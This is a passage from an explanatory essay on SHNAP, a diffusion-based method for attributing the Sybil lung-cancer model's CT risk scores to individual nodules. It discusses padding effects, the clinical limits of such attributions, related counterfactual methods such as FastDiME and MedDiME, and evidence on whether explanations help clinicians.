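Padding is added at the border of the image, though, and ribs, muscle and fat separate that border from the pleura, at the edge of the lung. The effect of padding can still spread inwards, because each layer passes it on and the feature maps shrink. Alsallakh and colleagues calculate that a two-dimensional ResNet-18 reduces an image of 225 × 225 pixels to an 8 × 8 grid. If Sybil reduced a 36 cm slice by as much, each cell would cover 4.5 cm, and the outermost cells could well include some lung.

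Other results make the link between padding and weak edges less direct. *Position, Padding and Predictions*, a 2021 study of image classification and segmentation, found that networks without padding did worse than padded ones, with the largest gap near the border.

Padding with zeros therefore works better than no padding at the border, and padding with mirrored values works better still. *Position, Padding and Predictions* also reports a substantial difference at the centre of the image, so padding affects more than the edges.

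One reason is that padding gives a network information about position. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) reports that a network predicted positions in an image much better with zero-padding than without it. According to *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022), the patterns that padding produces are significantly stronger in trained networks than in untrained ones. Sybil may therefore have learned to use position, whether from padding or from the anatomy around a nodule. Small nodules close to the pleura are often harmless lymph nodes, so a weaker response there could be a learned association, like the preference for the upper lobes. That association would still be dangerous, because adenocarcinoma mostly arises in the outer lung.

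The existing insertions could help to separate these explanations. The pleura also covers the inner surface of the lung, beside the heart and far from the border of the image. If responses are weak there too, padding is an unlikely cause. The lobe results are already slight evidence against padding, since the upper lobes have the strongest responses even though they reach close to the top of the scan, where three-dimensional convolutions also add zeros. But this is not decisive, because Alsallakh and colleagues found that padding can affect opposite sides differently. A direct test, taken from their work, would be to switch Sybil to mirrored padding and repeat the insertions.

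Insertion may also work less well near the pleura. If the program keeps only the part of a nodule that lies inside the lung, a round nodule 16 mm across centred 4 mm from the pleura loses about 16% of its volume, and one centred on the pleura loses half. The bridge may also redraw a dense nodule beside the dense chest wall as a thickening of the wall. In either case, Sybil would respond to a smaller or less distinct nodule. The radiologists' 110 pairs are too few to compare blending at the edge of the lung with blending in the middle for each setting of τ.

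The low scores for real cancers near the pleura came from unedited scans, which makes it less likely that blending explains the whole effect. An analyst could estimate how much blending contributes by restricting the regression to sites where the whole nodule fits inside the lung, and by having radiologists rate transplants at several distances from the pleura.

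## What the attributions can and cannot tell a clinician

Suppose a patient has one nodule, and Sybil's predicted risk is 30% on the original scan and 12% on the nodule-free scan. The logits differ by 1.1, so SHNAP gives the nodule a contribution of 1.1, and the RNC is 60%. Both numbers measure how much Sybil's score falls when the bridge's fill replaces the patient's own voxels in the mask. They describe how one model responds to two images, though a doctor will want them to describe the patient.

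### The chance that the nodule is malignant

An RNC of 60% does not mean a 60% chance that the nodule is cancer. If it did, the patient's overall risk would have to be at least 60%, but Sybil's estimate is 30%.

A more careful reader might treat the 12% as the chance of cancer anywhere else. A nodule with a 20% chance of malignancy would then bring the total to about 30%, since 1 − 0.88 × 0.80 is 0.296. But this works only if Sybil's risks are accurate for edited scans as well as real ones, which is hard to test because no real patient corresponds to an edited scan. It also assumes that the nodule gives no information about cancer elsewhere in the lungs. For a nodule that lowers the score, the same calculation gives a negative probability of malignancy.

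A small contribution doesn't mean a nodule is benign either, since some biopsy-confirmed cancers in LUNA25 had an RNC near zero. To estimate the chance that a particular nodule is malignant, a doctor should use a tool made for that purpose, such as the PanCan calculator or a model that scores nodules individually.

### The effect of surgery

When a nodule is erased from a scan, the change in Sybil's score does not predict what surgically removing the nodule would achieve. If the nodule is benign, removing it does not change the patient's risk of cancer. In one false positive that Sobieski and colleagues examined, nodules accounted for 78% of the predicted probability, but the dominant one may have been pneumonia, and surgery could not have lowered the patient's real risk by 78%.

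The benefit of removing a malignant nodule depends on whether the cancer has spread and whether the patient can tolerate the operation, and SHNAP measures neither. The malignant nodule at the pleura may well have been worth removing even though it contributed almost nothing to Sybil's score.

### The same patient without the disease

Sobieski and colleagues describe lesion removal with the do-operator, Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention that sets a variable to a chosen value. The notation is appropriate as long as readers remember that the intervention changes the scan, not the patient's history.

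A lung cancer can pull the pleura inwards, enlarge the lymph nodes in the centre of the chest, or block an airway so that the lung beyond it collapses. These changes lie outside the nodule's mask, so they remain in the nodule-free scan. Suppose the original logit is 0, the nodule-free logit is −0.8, and the logit would have been −1.6 if the cancer had never developed. SHNAP attributes 0.8 to the nodule, half of the disease's total effect on the score. The other half is included in the baseline term and looks like background.

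The two comparisons probably give almost the same answer for a small nodule in otherwise healthy lung, but they differ most in advanced disease. If a cancer has a low RNC, Sybil may therefore have detected it largely from its effects on the surrounding anatomy, which would be a much less worrying failure than missing the cancer altogether. An analyst could check this by using gSHNAP to mask any enlarged lymph nodes as separate regions.

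### What the baseline term hides

The baseline term combines the effects of everything outside the masks into a single number. These can include emphysema (damage to the lung's air sacs, often from smoking), signs of age, electrodes on the skin and any nodule missing from the list, so two patients may have the same baseline for different reasons.

Omitting a nodule from the list can also distort the contributions of the listed nodules. In the earlier example of the interchangeable pair, the logit is −3 with neither nodule and −1 with one or both. If both are listed, each gets a contribution of 1. If only one is listed, the other always stays in the scan, so removing the listed nodule changes nothing. The baseline becomes −1 and the listed nodule gets a contribution of zero. A doctor would conclude that this nodule had no effect on Sybil's logit, even though it is enough by itself to raise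 the logit by 2.

Sobieski and colleagues suggest that when there is no suspicious nodule, the risk should depend on background signs such as emphysema. But their method cannot easily measure how much emphysema contributes, because emphysema can spread through both lungs and has no outline to use as a mask. If an analyst masked one damaged patch, the bridge would probably fill the hole with more emphysema to match the damage around it, and the measured contribution would be near zero. Masking both lungs completely would leave the bridge with almost nothing to base a fill on.

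Very large lesions have an outline but are hard to replace. A mass more than 6.4 cm across is wider than the cubes the bridge works with, and even a somewhat smaller one leaves little healthy tissue in the cube to guide the replacement. This limitation matters more in an audit than to a doctor, who would investigate such a mass whatever Sybil's score, because a lung cancer model should respond most strongly to these lesions.

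### Logits and percentages

The RNC and the increase in risk can rank two patients' nodules in opposite orders. In the table, a nodule adds 2 to the logit of each of two patients with different backgrounds.

| | Risk without the nodule | Risk with the nodule | Increase | RNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low background risk | 0.5% | 3.6% | 3 points | 86% |
| High background risk | 30% | 76% | 46 points | 61% |

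A doctor deciding on a biopsy would probably care most about the increase, which is 15 times larger for the second patient. Neither of SHNAP's two summaries shows this increase directly.

The scale also affects whether two nodules seem to interact. Suppose the nodule-free logit is −4 and each of two nodules adds 2 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction on the logit scale. The predicted risk is then 1.8% with neither nodule, 11.9% with one and 50% with both. Each nodule adds about 10 percentage points alone, but together they add 48, so an analyst working in probabilities would report an interaction of 28 points. Both descriptions are correct, but telling a doctor that "the nodules reinforce each other" would be misleading if the effect came only from converting logits to probabilities. Showing the predicted risks with and without each nodule would avoid much of this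 confusion.

### Searching for a change that flips the decision

Most visual counterfactual methods start from the decision they want the classifier to reach, instead of from a lesion. As Sobieski and colleagues summarise it, the search looks for the edited image x̂ that minimises

s(x, x̂) − λ p(y′ | x̂)

Here s measures how much the edit changes the meaning of the original image x, p is the classifier's probability for the desired decision y′, and λ sets the weight on reaching that decision relative to keeping the image the same.

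Checking whether removing a lesion flips the classifier's decision can give a very different impression from the lesion's attribution. Suppose the cut-off for a positive result is 10%. Removing the nodule from the scan of the patient at the start of this section lowers the predicted risk from 30% to 12%, so the result stays positive even though the nodule is responsible for most of the score. For another patient at 10.5%, removing a nodule that contributes only 0.1 to the logit lowers the predicted risk to 9.6% and flips the result. A flip is useful to a doctor who wants to know how close a case was to the cut-off and what put it on that side, but several different edits might flip the same decision.

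An unconstrained search for a counterfactual can also spread the edit over the whole image. Sobieski and colleagues earlier developed region-constrained counterfactuals, which use a diffusion bridge to confine the edit to a chosen area of an ordinary photograph. The analyst can then ask whether any realistic change to that area would alter the decision. SHNAP instead makes one particular change, replacing a lesion with healthy tissue, and doesn't use the classifier to guide it.

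#### FastDiME

Weng, Pegios and colleagues describe FastDiME in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. FastDiME can search for image changes that flip a classifier's prediction, but its main use is closer to SHNAP's. It removes a suspected shortcut from an image, such as a pacemaker from a chest X-ray, and measures how much a disease classifier's output changes. In their illustration, the predicted probability of disease falls from 0.80 to 0.19.

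FastDiME adds some noise to the image and removes it in steps. At each step, a second classifier, which detects pacemakers, steers the image towards having none. Earlier software ran a complete diffusion process at every step to get a clean image for this classifier. FastDiME uses a quick estimate of the clean image instead, which makes it up to 20 times faster. It also compares the estimate with the original and restores the areas that have changed little, so the analyst doesn't have to draw a mask.

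Weng and colleagues tested the method on three classifiers trained to recognise an enlarged heart, controlling how much each relied on pacemakers as a shortcut. In the training data for the first, every patient with the disease had a pacemaker and no healthy patient did. For the second, 75% of diseased patients and 25% of healthy ones had a pacemaker, and for the third, 50% of both groups did. Adding or removing pacemakers changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12 respectively, so the method correctly ranked the classifiers by their reliance on pacemakers.

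Much of the 0.12 may come from side effects of the editing, since pacemakers were unrelated to disease in the third classifier's training data and the average change was close to zero once increases and decreases cancelled out. In a similar experiment with chest drains, adding a drain raised the most biased classifier's output by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, perhaps because the removal was incomplete. An analyst could test SHNAP in the same way by training a classifier to depend on nodules to a known degree and checking whether SHNAP recovers it.

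#### MedDiME

*MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) moved the search into a compressed version of the image. A 512 × 512 image becomes four grids of 64 × 64 numbers, and the method edits only the 20% or 30% of grid positions that most affect the classifier, plus a small margin. On skin images, it flipped 96.6% of decisions between melanoma and harmless mole, and 91.8% of decisions about whether a ruler was present. It was about four times faster than FastDiME and used one-thirteenth of the memory.

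MedDiME would be difficult to apply to Sybil because it works on two-dimensional images and is guided by a classifier that Zeng and colleagues trained on the compressed data. A hospital would want an explanation of the model it already has, and SHNAP needs only that model's scores.

| Method | What the analyst supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| SHNAP | A list of lesions with masks | Each lesion's contribution to the score |
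| FastDiME, for shortcuts | A type of object, with examples to train a detector | The change in score when the object is added or removed |
| MedDiME and other flip searches | The decision to reach | An edited image that the classifier places in the other class |

An auditor could use flip searches to suggest features that nobody thought to list, then use removal to measure how much a suspected feature affects the score.

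### Do explanations help clinicians?

Sobieski and colleagues did not test SHNAP with clinicians as users. Their two radiologists judged only how realistic the edited scans looked. Neither the FastDiME nor the MedDiME paper reports a reader study, and Kelly and colleagues leave to future work whether clinicians find their counterfactuals useful. Evidence on how clinicians use explanations therefore has to come from studies of other kinds of explanation, mostly heatmaps.

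The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies, only four of them on CT. In 33 of the studies, ten or fewer people evaluated the explanations, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. Most of the studies that measured trust or diagnostic performance reported improvements, but the larger studies it describes had less encouraging results for heatmaps.

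| Participants | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | 25 brain MRIs alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a heatmap as well | Accuracy of 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5% |
| 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer | AI output with increasing amounts of explanation | Lower accuracy with more explanation, no effect on trust |
| 45 emergency physicians | Predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during routine work | No change in their diagnoses |
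| 92 radiologists | AI suggestions with heatmaps, with or without numerical attributes | No reduction in reliance on wrong suggestions |
| 118 non-experts | Counterfactual images or one of two types of heatmap | Better understanding, trust and satisfaction with counterfactuals |

Nearly all of the neurosurgeons' improvement came from the prediction. Adding the heatmap brought a further 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. When the explanations led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

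Poor heatmaps could be part of the problem. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* described this weakness in 2022. SHNAP avoids it by assigning its numbers to nodules that someone has already located. But better localisation may not be enough. In the experiment with 92 radiologists, explanations that the researchers had designed by hand still did not stop the radiologists from following wrong advice.

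The counterfactual result is the most favourable to methods like SHNAP, but its participants had no medical expertise. Ud Din and colleagues count these 118 participants among the 861 clinicians in their review, and the study is their strongest evidence that explanations based on examples work better than heatmaps. Greater trust is a doubtful benefit unless the model is reliable. In one small study in the review, ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions even on cases chosen because the AI was wrong.

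A more recent lung CT study, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), reports much better results. With heatmaps, its three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and read about 25% faster. On 912 images, that is a drop from about 30 errors per reader to one. However, each radiologist read the images without heatmaps first, so both gains may partly come from seeing the images a second time. The high starting accuracy also suggests that the images were easier than the indeterminate nodules on which 65 radiologists averaged an AUC of 0.70.

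Doctors may not agree on which explanation they want. Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2024), in *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, showed 54 medical professionals ten images of the bowel with two heatmaps each, one of them based on Shapley values. Participants generally rated the non-Shapley heatmap higher for trust and understanding, but their agreement on which was more helpful for a given image was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). The Shapley heatmap divided the image into patches of similar pixels, which are harder to interpret than nodules, so this is only weak evidence about how doctors would respond to SHNAP.

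SHNAP could influence doctors in either direction. In the missed cancer, where the nodules accounted for only 11% of a low predicted risk, one doctor might notice that a spiky nodule had barely affected Sybil's score and disregard the score. Another might take the 11% as reassurance about the nodule. A useful trial would randomly assign doctors to see Sybil's score alone, with an attention map, or with SHNAP, and compare how often they recommend the right follow-up. The trial would need to include scans that Sybil gets wrong.

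### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

SHNAP is a post-hoc method, meaning it explains a finished model whose workings people cannot follow directly. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that such methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection from bias that their supporters expect, at least for decisions about individual patients. The reader studies since then mostly support this view. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) warns against requiring explanations of black-box medical AI, because such a requirement can currently produce only post-hoc ones.

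In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black-box model, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. She proposes using models that people can understand from the start. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) describes such a model for diabetic eye disease. It adds up evidence from small patches of a retinal photograph and can display the patches that counted most. Six ophthalmologists graded photographs unaided, with the model's prediction, and with both the prediction and the patches. This design can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, although three of the six ophthalmologists also co-wrote the paper.

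Rudin's argument applies only partly to SHNAP. Many post-hoc methods fit a simple model to a complicated one and can misstate what the complicated one does. SHNAP's logits are Sybil's real outputs on the edited scans, so a reader can check any claim about removing a nodule by comparing the scores with and without it. But SHNAP cannot show why Sybil responds as it does, and it leaves the whole baseline unexplained. With an interpretable model, a reader could inspect the background too.

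Ghassemi supports a different use of explanations, which is to help people find a model's flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of her 2020 talk. She also cited an experiment in which people caught fewer of a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula. She thinks doctors need to know when the model is likely to be wrong.

Unlike a doctor with one patient, an auditor can compare thousands of scans, repeat a surprising result with another inpainter, and spend weeks on the analysis. Random errors in individual attributions largely average out across many scans, but a consistent flaw in the fills or masks does not. The auditor also makes a different decision, which is whether to deploy, retrain or restrict the model. One well-checked failure can be enough to justify a restriction.

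An audit could help doctors without showing them any attributions. For example, if further tests confirm that ECG electrodes affect Sybil's score, a hospital could warn the radiologist that the score is unreliable when electrodes are present.
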